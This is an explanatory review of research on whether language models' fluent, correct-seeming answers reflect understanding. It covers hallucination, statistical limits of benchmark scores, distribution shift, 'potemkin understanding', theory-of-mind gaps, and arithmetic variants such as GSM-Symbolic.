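# Coherence and understanding in language models, and why past accuracy does not guarantee future reliability

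## Coherent answers, understanding and the limits of a record of correct answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text is likely to continue. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them about subjects such as medicine, law and engineering, and the answers usually read well and are often right. When a person answers like that, listeners assume that the person understands the topic and will probably answer the next question correctly too. That inference is less reliable for language models, and researchers have run many experiments to study the problem. Most of these experiments take questions that a model answers correctly, change one thing, and count how many answers are still right.

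### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This randomness is why the same question can get different answers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text. Further training, called post-training, then makes the model more likely to give answers that human raters prefer or automatic graders mark as correct.

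OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining data are examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling, grammar and the shape of a good explanation follow patterns that recur in millions of documents, so a large model reproduces them almost perfectly. A particular person's birthday follows no such pattern, and a model trained on thousands of sentences about birthdays can produce another flawlessly written one with any date in it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

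The same paper proves a lower bound on such errors. The proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as an error otherwise. The model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate, which is high where the training data offer no way to tell true statements from false ones. This applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the data is true. A model can still avoid false answers by declining to answer.

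Post-training can instil that restraint, and partly does, but the usual scoring rewards guessing because it gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model scores slightly higher. Human raters also introduce a bias, because they tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of the causes of confident falsehoods. False answers are about as fluent as true ones, so fluency gives readers little help in telling them apart.

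Explanations have the same weakness. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models choose settings for a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) and for machine-learning runs. He checked separately whether the model's changes helped and whether its stated reasons matched the measurements. The success rate was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations for the compiler, but 30 points lower for the machine-learning runs. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, because the study covered only two tasks and the 95% interval for the 61-point difference between them runs from 33 to 91 points. The more important finding is that success and correct explanation can diverge in either direction while the explanations remain coherent.

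### Coherence, consistency, accuracy, reliability and understanding

Suppose a harbour office uses a language model to answer enquiries on its website. A visitor writes that high tide was at six this morning and asks when the next one is. The model's answer is six tomorrow morning, because the Earth turns once under the Moon each day. This answer has *coherence*, meaning that it reads well and its parts fit together, but it is wrong. Most coasts have two high tides a day, about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, so the visitor should expect the next one at around 6:25 in the evening.

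*Consistency* is agreement between a model's answers to related questions. If a model tells one visitor that a coast has one high tide a day and tells another that it has two, a tester can establish that at least one answer is false without knowing anything about tides. (Some papers call such conflict "incoherence", which is easily confused with incoherence within a single answer.) Agreement doesn't establish that the answers are true, because a model that always says the coast has one high tide a day, 24 hours apart, is consistent even if the coast has two.

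*Accuracy* is the share of a particular set of questions that a model answers correctly. Researchers usually measure it on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Reliability* is how dependably a model will give correct answers over repeated attempts and over the questions people will actually ask it. The harbour model could score 95% on a benchmark of tide questions and still be unreliable for the harbour office. It might give the right time on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday to the same question, or visitors might mostly ask about storm surges, which the benchmark barely covers.

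*Understanding* is hard to define, but a working definition is a grasp of a subject that supports correct answers across the different ways of asking about it and using it. For example, someone might be asked whether high water would still come about fifty minutes later each day if the Moon were twice as far away. The Moon's tide-raising force falls with the cube of its distance, so it would drop to an eighth of its present strength. The Sun's force, now a little under half the Moon's, would then be the stronger of the two, and high water would come at roughly the same time each day. A tide table doesn't contain this answer, but someone who understands tides can work it out. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can have understanding in any fuller sense, but experimenters can test for understanding as defined here.

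### Four accounts of understanding and how to test them

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) start by asking what a doctor would want to know about a model when deciding whether to trust its diagnosis. They find that her questions match the established philosophical accounts of what understanding is.

She might want to know whether the model's output would change in the right way if something about the disease changed. On causal accounts, understanding a thing means grasping what it depends on and what would happen if someone intervened. Asking the model about a hypothetical change, such as moving the Moon, tests for this kind of understanding. The test works best when few texts discuss the change, since otherwise the model may reproduce a published answer.

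The tester might instead care whether the model's success is robust. Philosophers who treat understanding as a kind of cognitive control see it as a cluster of abilities, which should survive changes that leave a problem's structure alone and extend to really new cases. To test for this, she asks about another port, changes the numbers or rewords the question. A *reformulation* is a change that should not affect a competent answerer's success. A *variant* is a new question made from an existing one by a stated change. Much of the experimental work on language models tests for robustness, and the working definition above also emphasizes it. One reason is surely that such tests need only the model's answers and are easy to grade.

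If understanding means grasping connections, isolated correct answers are weak evidence of it. The doctor would compare the diagnosis with what the model says about the course of the disease, its complications and its treatment. At the harbour, a tester could ask for the interval between high tides, the time of low water and the number of high tides in a week, and check whether the figures agree. An interval of 12 hours and 25 minutes allows thirteen or fourteen high tides in a week, so an answer of seven would show that the model had not connected the two figures.

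The remaining view is that understanding is unification, the compression of many cases under a rule. Someone who has memorised ten years of tide tables and someone who knows the rule behind them will give the same answers for those ten years. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask about the eleventh year or, for a language model, about a setting that few texts describe. Researchers can also look inside the model. Queloz and Beckmann cite work on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, which found that the same 28 neurons handle both ordinary addition and questions such as which month comes eight months after June. This is fairly direct evidence of a shared rule, which a test score cannot provide.

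These tests can give different results. A model could give correct tide times for every port in the world and still get them wrong if the Moon's orbit changed.

### What a run of correct answers supports

Say the harbour model answers 100 test questions and gets all of them right. How high could its error rate still be? If the model errs on a fraction p of such questions, and the questions are independent of one another, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

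(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With n = 100, the exact bound is 2.95%. A model with a higher error rate would have less than a one in twenty chance of answering all 100 questions correctly. A perfect score on 100 questions is therefore still consistent with an error rate of about 3%, though the true rate may be far lower.

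Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, applies it to tests that try to draw harmful output from a model. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57%. A tester would need about 3,000 prompts with no harmful output to rule out a rate of one in a thousand at the same level of confidence.

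An error rate of a few per cent matters more when someone relies on many answers. At a 3% error rate, a user who needs twenty correct answers in a row will get them only 54% of the time. Models that all score perfectly on a test of ordinary size can also have quite different failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated school mathematics problems from templates, with an evaluation size of one million. On one template, the failure rate was 0.025% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, 0.033% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. At those rates, each model would more likely than not answer a thousand questions without an error.

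The calculation assumes that the observations are independent, which is often untrue. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 linked observations can carry far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If the 100 tide questions are really 20 questions in five near-identical versions each, and the model always gets all five versions right or all five wrong, the tester has only 20 observations, and the upper bound rises from 3% to about 14%. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can be a more serious problem, because a perfect score may then show little more than recall.

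### When the mix of questions changes

Even a long, independent record covers only questions from the same source. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam, as Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) write in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Applying that figure to other tasks requires a further assumption.

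Take a model that answers 99% of familiar questions correctly and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If a share u of the questions is unfamiliar, its overall accuracy in per cent is

99 × (1 − u) + 40 × u = 99 − 59u.

The same model scores about 96% when 5% of the questions are unfamiliar and 69.5% when half are. A difference between the mix of questions used in testing and the mix a model is given later is called *distribution shift*.

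The 96% score does not show that the model is unreliable on unfamiliar questions. In a test of 100 questions, five of them unfamiliar, the model will make about one error on the 95 familiar questions and three on the other five. A model that errs on 4% of all questions, familiar or not, would get the same score, but its score would not change if the test included more unfamiliar questions. Telling the two models apart requires sorting the questions by familiarity and collecting many more unfamiliar ones, because even five correct answers out of five would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 45%.

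Real models show gaps of this size. Zhao's *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user with nine-tenths of the work like the easier set could expect about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. These mixes are invented, and the study didn't measure real ones either. Software engineers call the frequencies with which different demands occur in actual use the *operational profile*. The study defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from a stated operational profile. A task here can be a whole series of related prompts, because single prompts within a conversation are not independent.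 On this definition, a model has a separate reliability for each pattern of use.

By the same reasoning, a collection of trick questions that defeat a model shows that the faults exist, and may well refute a claim that the model understands the subject, but it doesn't show how often users will run into those faults. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each surfaced, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that surfaces every five years would lower it by 0.2.

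In principle, someone who knows the profile can reweight the test results and get a fair estimate. Queloz and Beckmann explain why the doctor in their example often cannot. She consulted the model because the case was unusual. To know which past cases resemble it, she would need to know the disease, which is what she is trying to find out. She needs some reason to expect that the model's ability on other cases will carry over to this one.

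### Why exams work for people, and whether the reason holds for models

A medical licensing exam has the same statistical limits as any benchmark, and doctors soon see cases that were not on it. Exams still work tolerably well because human abilities tend to be correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor, in effect one number per person, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores across a set of tests.

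People also misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. Every haiku that person writes will be wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. The researchers use this regularity in a formal argument about which questions are enough to test understanding. A person who can explain a method also normally uses it, so an examiner can take a good explanation as evidence of skill.

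Something like Spearman's pattern holds for language models, and more strongly. Krakauer found that one factor accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, a much better sample. These figures are evidence against the idea that models' abilities are a random patchwork. Some of the correlation probably reflects release dates, as Krakauer warns, since newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. He finds that the share falls to 64% among models released from September 2024 on, but that figure is based on only four models.

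The larger problem is that these studies compare total scores between models. They support the inference that a model that does better than others at mathematics will probably also do better at programming. They do not show that a model that states a rule correctly will also apply it, which is what an examiner infers about a person.

Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures what its makers intend it to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this concept to language-model benchmarks. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that scores on human tests mean the same thing for models as for people only under a stricter condition, *measurement invariance*. It requires that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Scores can mislead when models take personality questionnaires,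 which commonly include reversed items, where agreement lowers the score. A model that picks the same option every time therefore scores near the middle of the scale, close to the human average, and appears to have an ordinary personality.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested whether models that can calculate a mechanical limit also reject problems that exceed it. They gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some with loads or speeds beyond the point of collapse. When asked for the limits in separate questions, three models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a typical error of at most 0.014%. Yet none of the three rejected more than 2 of the 20 impossible beams in the main test, although some loads were 10 or 30% too high. In one reply Opus 5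 stated that the load exceeded the collapse point, but still gave figures for the beam and marked the problem "solved". An engineer who had calculated a limit of 1.70 and then read a load of 2.21 would be very unlikely to do this.

The wording of the beam problems may explain part of the result. They left one assumption about a support unstated, and on a generous reading all but six of the impossible beams become possible. But when Yang and Wang stated the assumption, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20. When they asked only whether designs in a new set were feasible, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible one they received. The models could recognize impossible designs but did not reliably do so when giving a full answer.

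The strongest models in the experiment mostly did not have this gap. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, GPT-6-Astra rejected 69, and none of the three rejected a valid one. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both scored ten out of ten on the limit calculations, so an engineer comparing them on those alone would have seen no difference.

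## Defining a concept correctly and failing to use it

A model may state a rule correctly and still not follow it, as when it calculates a limit but doesn't reject a beam that exceeds it. Mancoridis and colleagues built a formal argument and a benchmark around this problem. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a short poem whose first line ends in "out". "About" would have worked, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

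Someone who had never heard of ABAB might well write "soft", but could not have explained the rhyme scheme. Someone with a poor ear for rhyme might also write it, but would not have caught the mistake afterwards. The researchers argue that no human would give this combination of answers. They call this pattern *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

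### Why a few questions can be enough

In the formal argument, a concept is a set of rules that sorts cases, so "haiku" is a concept and "Lincoln was born in 1809" is not. Let X be all the pieces of text that bear on the concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives every x in X the value 1 (valid) or 0 (not valid). Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might hold, which means f\* and a limited number of misunderstandings. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of items from X with this property:

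if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets everything in S right must therefore have the concept right, because no human misunderstanding would produce the same answers.

Suppose everyone has one of three ideas of what a haiku is: three lines of five, seven and five syllables (the correct one), three lines of five, eight and five, or any three short lines. A teacher shows them two poems, one with lines of five, seven and five syllables and one with lines of four, six and four. People with the second idea will reject the first poem, and people with the third idea will accept the second poem. Only people with the correct idea will accept the first and reject the second, so the two poems form a keystone set.

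A model might follow the correct rule except that it rejects any poem mentioning winter. If neither test poem mentions winter, the model passes, but it will still reject many real haiku. The paper's term for an item that such a model gets wrong is *potemkin*.

The exam works for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might hold, is the same as F_h or a subset of it, since the exam would still work if models had fewer kinds of misunderstanding than people. If even one model passes a keystone set but gets something else wrong, the condition does not hold. This logic is sound, but applying it requires questions that really are a keystone set for people. The researchers chose definitions, reasoning that we trust anyone who can clearly define a haiku to understand what one is.

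### The benchmark and its doubled error rates

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques such as analogy and slant rhyme, nine ideas from game theory, and eleven psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 each defined every concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them.

When the model defined a concept correctly, it then had to use the concept in three tasks. In the classification task, it judged whether an example was a true instance. The examples included entries from recent poetry competitions, games written by economics doctoral students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In the generation task, the model wrote its own example that had to meet extra conditions, such as involving friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".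 In the editing task, it changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, a true instance.

The *potemkin rate* is based on the share of these answers that were wrong, given a correct definition. It came to 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for generation and editing. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but its figures for the seven models average 0.55.) The three numbers are not on the same scale. Classification has two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets half of them right, and the researchers doubled the error rate to make pure guessing score 1. Undoing this gives

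0.55 ÷ 2 = 0.275,

or 27.5% wrong and 72.5% right.

The doubling is meant to account for guessing, though some readers have objected that it merely makes the numbers bigger. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. Setting this equal to 0.725 gives k = 0.45, so the model would be guessing on the other 55%, which is the reported rate. But anyone who reads 0.55 as an error rate will wrongly conclude that models made the most mistakes in classification. They made fewer there than in generation or editing, where 40% of the answers were wrong.

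### Would people do better?

The paper has no measured human baseline. The selected examples in its appendix show that models make mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they don't show that most of the errors are of this kind. People would get some of the tasks wrong too. In one, the model had to produce a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can gain without someone else losing), and sometimes every number had to be different. Plenty of economics students who can define Pareto optimality would fail on a first attempt because they lost track of the payoffs.

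The answer key for the psychological biases is also open to doubt. Three psychologists labelled each Reddit post and the majority decided, so a two-to-one split counted as much as a unanimous vote. DeepSeek-R1 classified about 91% of the game-theory examples correctly and 59% of the bias examples. It may well be worse at spotting biases, but some of the difference probably comes from posts that experts would disagree about.

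The missing baseline matters to the argument as well as to the size of the effect. If some people can recite a definition and then misjudge examples, as students who cram for exams often do, then F_h contains an interpretation that agrees with f\* on the definition and differs from it elsewhere. A definition then isn't a keystone, and when a model defines a concept correctly but misuses it, that doesn't show that it misunderstands the concept in a way no human could.

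Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tried a larger keystone, which required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition. They counted a concept as understood if the model then classified ten more examples correctly. They report that the share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with no extra questions to 0.40 with four, which they consider a modest gain. But ten out of ten is a strict standard. A model that classifies 91% of examples correctly would meet it only about 39% of the time, since 0.91^10 ≈ 0.39. A correct definition and four correct classifications may therefore be a fairly good test.

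These objections weaken the claim that the models fail in ways people don't, but they affect the practical finding much less. The models defined concepts correctly 94% of the time but then used them correctly between 60% and 72.5% of the time, so a user who judged the models by their definitions would have been badly misled, however well people do on the same tasks.

### Models that grade their own answers

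A wrong answer after a correct definition could come from a consistent misunderstanding, like the rule about winter poems, or from conflicting ideas that fit no single rule. To find out which, the researchers had nine models produce five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each example was a true instance. The paper calls disagreement between the two steps "incoherence", though it measures inconsistency. Disagreement ranged from 1.5% for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model (a model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), to 32% for GPT-4o. The paper reports double these rates, as 0.03 and 0.64.

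The table below gives Mancoridis and colleagues' results for all the tests. They doubled the error rates in every column except "Generate" and "Edit". The last column comes from a separate test of whether models agree with their own answers to questions they wrote.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit | Judging own examples | Judging own answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
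| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

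The researchers conclude that potemkins come from conflicting ideas as well as from wrong ones. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better than the other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash misclassified the researchers' examples about as often as GPT-4o did, but it seldom contradicted itself about its own examples, possibly because they were easier and more typical. A model can also contradict itself and still show fairly good judgement, as when GPT-4o wrote a bad rhyme in the cat poem and then correctly recognised that it was bad.

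The test behind the last column started from MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five new questions on the same concept, answer them, and write a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers. It should have accepted the originals and rejected the altered ones, but its verdict differed from the expected one 31% of the time, which gives the doubled rate of 0.62.

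The paper presents this figure as a lower bound on potemkins. Whenever the grader rejects an answer, the model has misunderstood something, either when it answered (if the answer was wrong) or when it graded (if the answer was right). If the grader accepts a wrong answer, the misunderstanding goes uncounted, so the true rate can only be higher. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a question that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about two people at a family reunion, in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. The model correctly answered that the two are third cousins, since they are great-grandchildren of two brothers. But when it graded this answer, it marked it wrong.

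The argument assumes that every new question has one right answer. If the model writes an ambiguous question, it may give one defensible answer and prefer another when grading, without misunderstanding the concept at either step. The researchers reply that writing questions unrelated to the concept would itself be a sign of misunderstanding, and that they did not see this happen. But a question can be on topic and still be badly worded, and people who know their subject write such questions all the time. If a fifth of the questions were ambiguous enough to make answer and grade clash half the time, they would account for 10 of the 31 percentage points. (The fifth is an invented figure.)

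The instructions to the grader create a similar problem. The grader was supposed to accept an answer only if the reasoning was also completely correct, so it could reject a right answer over a loosely worded explanation. And if the model tried to add a subtle error but left the answer true, a grader that correctly accepted the result would still raise the count.

The 0.62 is better understood as how often these models disagree with themselves when they check their own work. Even with perfect questions, it would not be a lower bound on wrong answers, because a model that answered everything correctly but graded badly, as in the cousin example, would get a high rate. The models also rank quite differently on this test than on the other self-grading test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was second worst at judging its own examples but best at judging its own answers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did well at judging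 its examples but was worst at judging its answers. This suggests that the two tests don't measure a single underlying confusion about concepts.

### Evidence from newer models

More recent tests of the gap between stating and using a rule are small and designed differently from the potemkin benchmark. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) uses Hotelling's model of competition, in which rival sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried one out in only 1 of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of the five test conditions it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, 25.9% of the time each. *Scaffolding the Strategist* treats the gap as closed in that condition, although its table still lists a gap of 14.8%. This is apparently the share of cases in which GPT-5-mini described the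 right strategy but did not follow it, a mismatch that equal totals can hide.

Larger models have made the same kind of mistake. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked models to work out the rules of a parallel physical world, rewrite them in operational form and make predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. In both trials it failed, Opus 4.7 stated the rules correctly but dropped or distorted one when it rewrote them. Five trials per model are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and Yang and Wang's beam problems suggest that the strongest models of late 2026 may no longer make some mistakes of this kind.

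### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to people. It allows a cleaner test than poems and payoff tables do, because a single short story can support one question about what someone knows and another about what that person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,147 such stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside at a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

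The stories avoid words like "sees" and "believes", which could hint at the answer. Language models drafted 3,600 of them, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid in every respect. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each got more than 95% of the awareness questions right, but their accuracy dropped by at least 30% when predicting behaviour. Of the 21 models, only OpenAI's o1-preview scored above 80% on behaviour, with 84.1%. The study includes some comparison with people, which the potemkin benchmark lacks, and they were more consistent across the three types of question.

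Guessing would score 50%, and many models scored much lower. GPT-4o-mini scored 93.0% on awareness, 40.6% on behaviour and 22.3% on whether the behaviour was reasonable. On that last question it usually chose the wrong answer, judging Mary as though she knew what the reader knows. This error is systematic, and a tester who has seen it can predict it fairly easily.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether models with this gap lack an ability or fail to use one they have. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but got only 27.5% of the applied questions right, with 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment. The 99.4% depends partly on the method. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the candidate answers, whereas Gu and colleagues had models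 write their answers and got about 88% for the same model, but the gap is large with either figure.

A reminder about the character's mental state raised Llama's score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Brief extra training on an answered question from a similar story raised it only to 37.1%, and the two together raised it to 69.7%. Putting the answered question in the prompt worked about as well, at 66.0%, so most of the improvement required no change to the model.

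Judgment was much harder to improve. The answered example that helped with behaviour cut Llama's judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. With the reminder and the extra training combined, Llama averaged 51.7% on the applied questions, which implies a judgment score of about 34%, still worse than guessing.

So the standard test underestimates what the model can do, at least on questions about behaviour. Saxena and colleagues do not conclude that the model had the missing knowledge all along, because an answered example may supply some of it. For most users, the score that matters is the one without reminders. When someone simply asks what Mary will do, the model is right 28.9% of the time, unless they already know to remind it.

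The gap also varies a good deal between benchmarks. On OpenToM, whose stories involve several characters, it was at most 8.5 percentage points for all three models, and one model did slightly better on the applied questions. On DynToM, which follows mental states as they change, the best model scored only 42.2% even when given a full table of the characters' mental states, so the models evidently needed more than a reminder of those states. All three models were small, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so these results are weak evidence about the largest models.

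### Whether reasoning models are more robust

DeepSeek built the reasoning model R1 on the same base as V3, so the two can be compared fairly directly on the potemkin benchmark, where lower scores are better. R1 contradicted itself less about its own examples (0.04 against 0.13) and classified somewhat better (0.47 against 0.57), but it did worse at editing (0.52 against 0.36). On SimpleToM, o1-preview was the best at predicting behaviour, while GPT-5, also a reasoning model, showed the usual drop. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't guarantee that it will apply what it can state correctly.

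In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found a clearer benefit from written reasoning. They wrote fourteen new stories based on small alterations that had once made GPT-3 fail standard theory-of-mind tests. On ten of the stories, Claude earned full marks with written reasoning and 70% without it. Three other reasoning models scored between 85% and 90% on the same ten.

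In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but when asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that he had just put the toys in. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent at finding solutions they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding. The large effect of reminders on Llama fits that conclusion, though fourteen stories are too few to settle the matter.

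GPT-5 earned half marks on two of the other four stories, and all other scores on those four were zero. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is away. The model must say where Adu will look when he comes back. The difficulty appears to be that the flower is in plain view, so Adu will see where it is as soon as he enters. According to its reasoning summary, Claude classified the story as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest because he did not know about the move. It applied a familiar concept step by step to a case where the concept did not hold.

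## School arithmetic with the names and numbers changed

A child who can work out how many apples Tom has left after giving away 5 of his 12 can do the same for Aisha's 31 pencils. If a language model solves the first problem and fails the second, it may have relied on its memory of similar problems. School arithmetic suits this kind of test because a program can change the numbers and compute the new answer, so a researcher can produce thousands of variants with little effort.

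*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It starts from GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and by 2024 GPT-4o got 95% of them right.

### From one problem to fifty

The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K and replaced the names and numbers with variables. One of the resulting templates goes roughly like this:

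> [Name] has [x] building blocks, [y] stuffed animals and [z] stacking rings for her nephew. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to [t] toys. How many balls were in the tube?

In one real variant, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 animals and 30 rings, and the total is 238, so the tube held 238 − 148 = 90 balls. An invented variant might give Amina 12 blocks, 8 animals, 9 rings and a total of 40, which leaves 40 − 29 = 11 balls. Both are solved by adding up the known items and subtracting the sum from the total.

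Each template also set a range for every variable and conditions the numbers had to meet, such as producing a whole-number answer. The researchers generated 50 variants per template and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions in 50 sets of 100, each containing one variant of every problem. They tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples before each question.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the 100 original problems than they typically did on the variants. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% on the originals to an average of 79.1% on the variants, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o's score hardly changed (95% and 94.9%). Scores also varied from one set of variants to the next. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers.

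Longer problems lowered the scores further. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A harder version adds another price cut after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a 25% discount on bills above $10. Gemma 2 27B scored 88.3% on the ordinary variants, 80.7% with one extra clause and 63.4% with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this accelerating fall was consistent with models matching patterns rather than reasoning. But a conditional discount makes the problem harder for anyone, so the fall is weaker evidence of pattern matching than a failure after a change of name. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored between 92% and 96% at every length.

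### Adding a clause that doesn't matter

Accuracy fell most when the researchers instead added a statement that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added statement is that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so Oliver has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

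Phi-3-mini scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and 18.0% on problems with an added irrelevant clause. Stronger models' scores fell less. Between variants without the clause and those with it, GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-mini from 94.5% to 66.0%, and o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the clause helped some weaker models a lot but made little difference to others.

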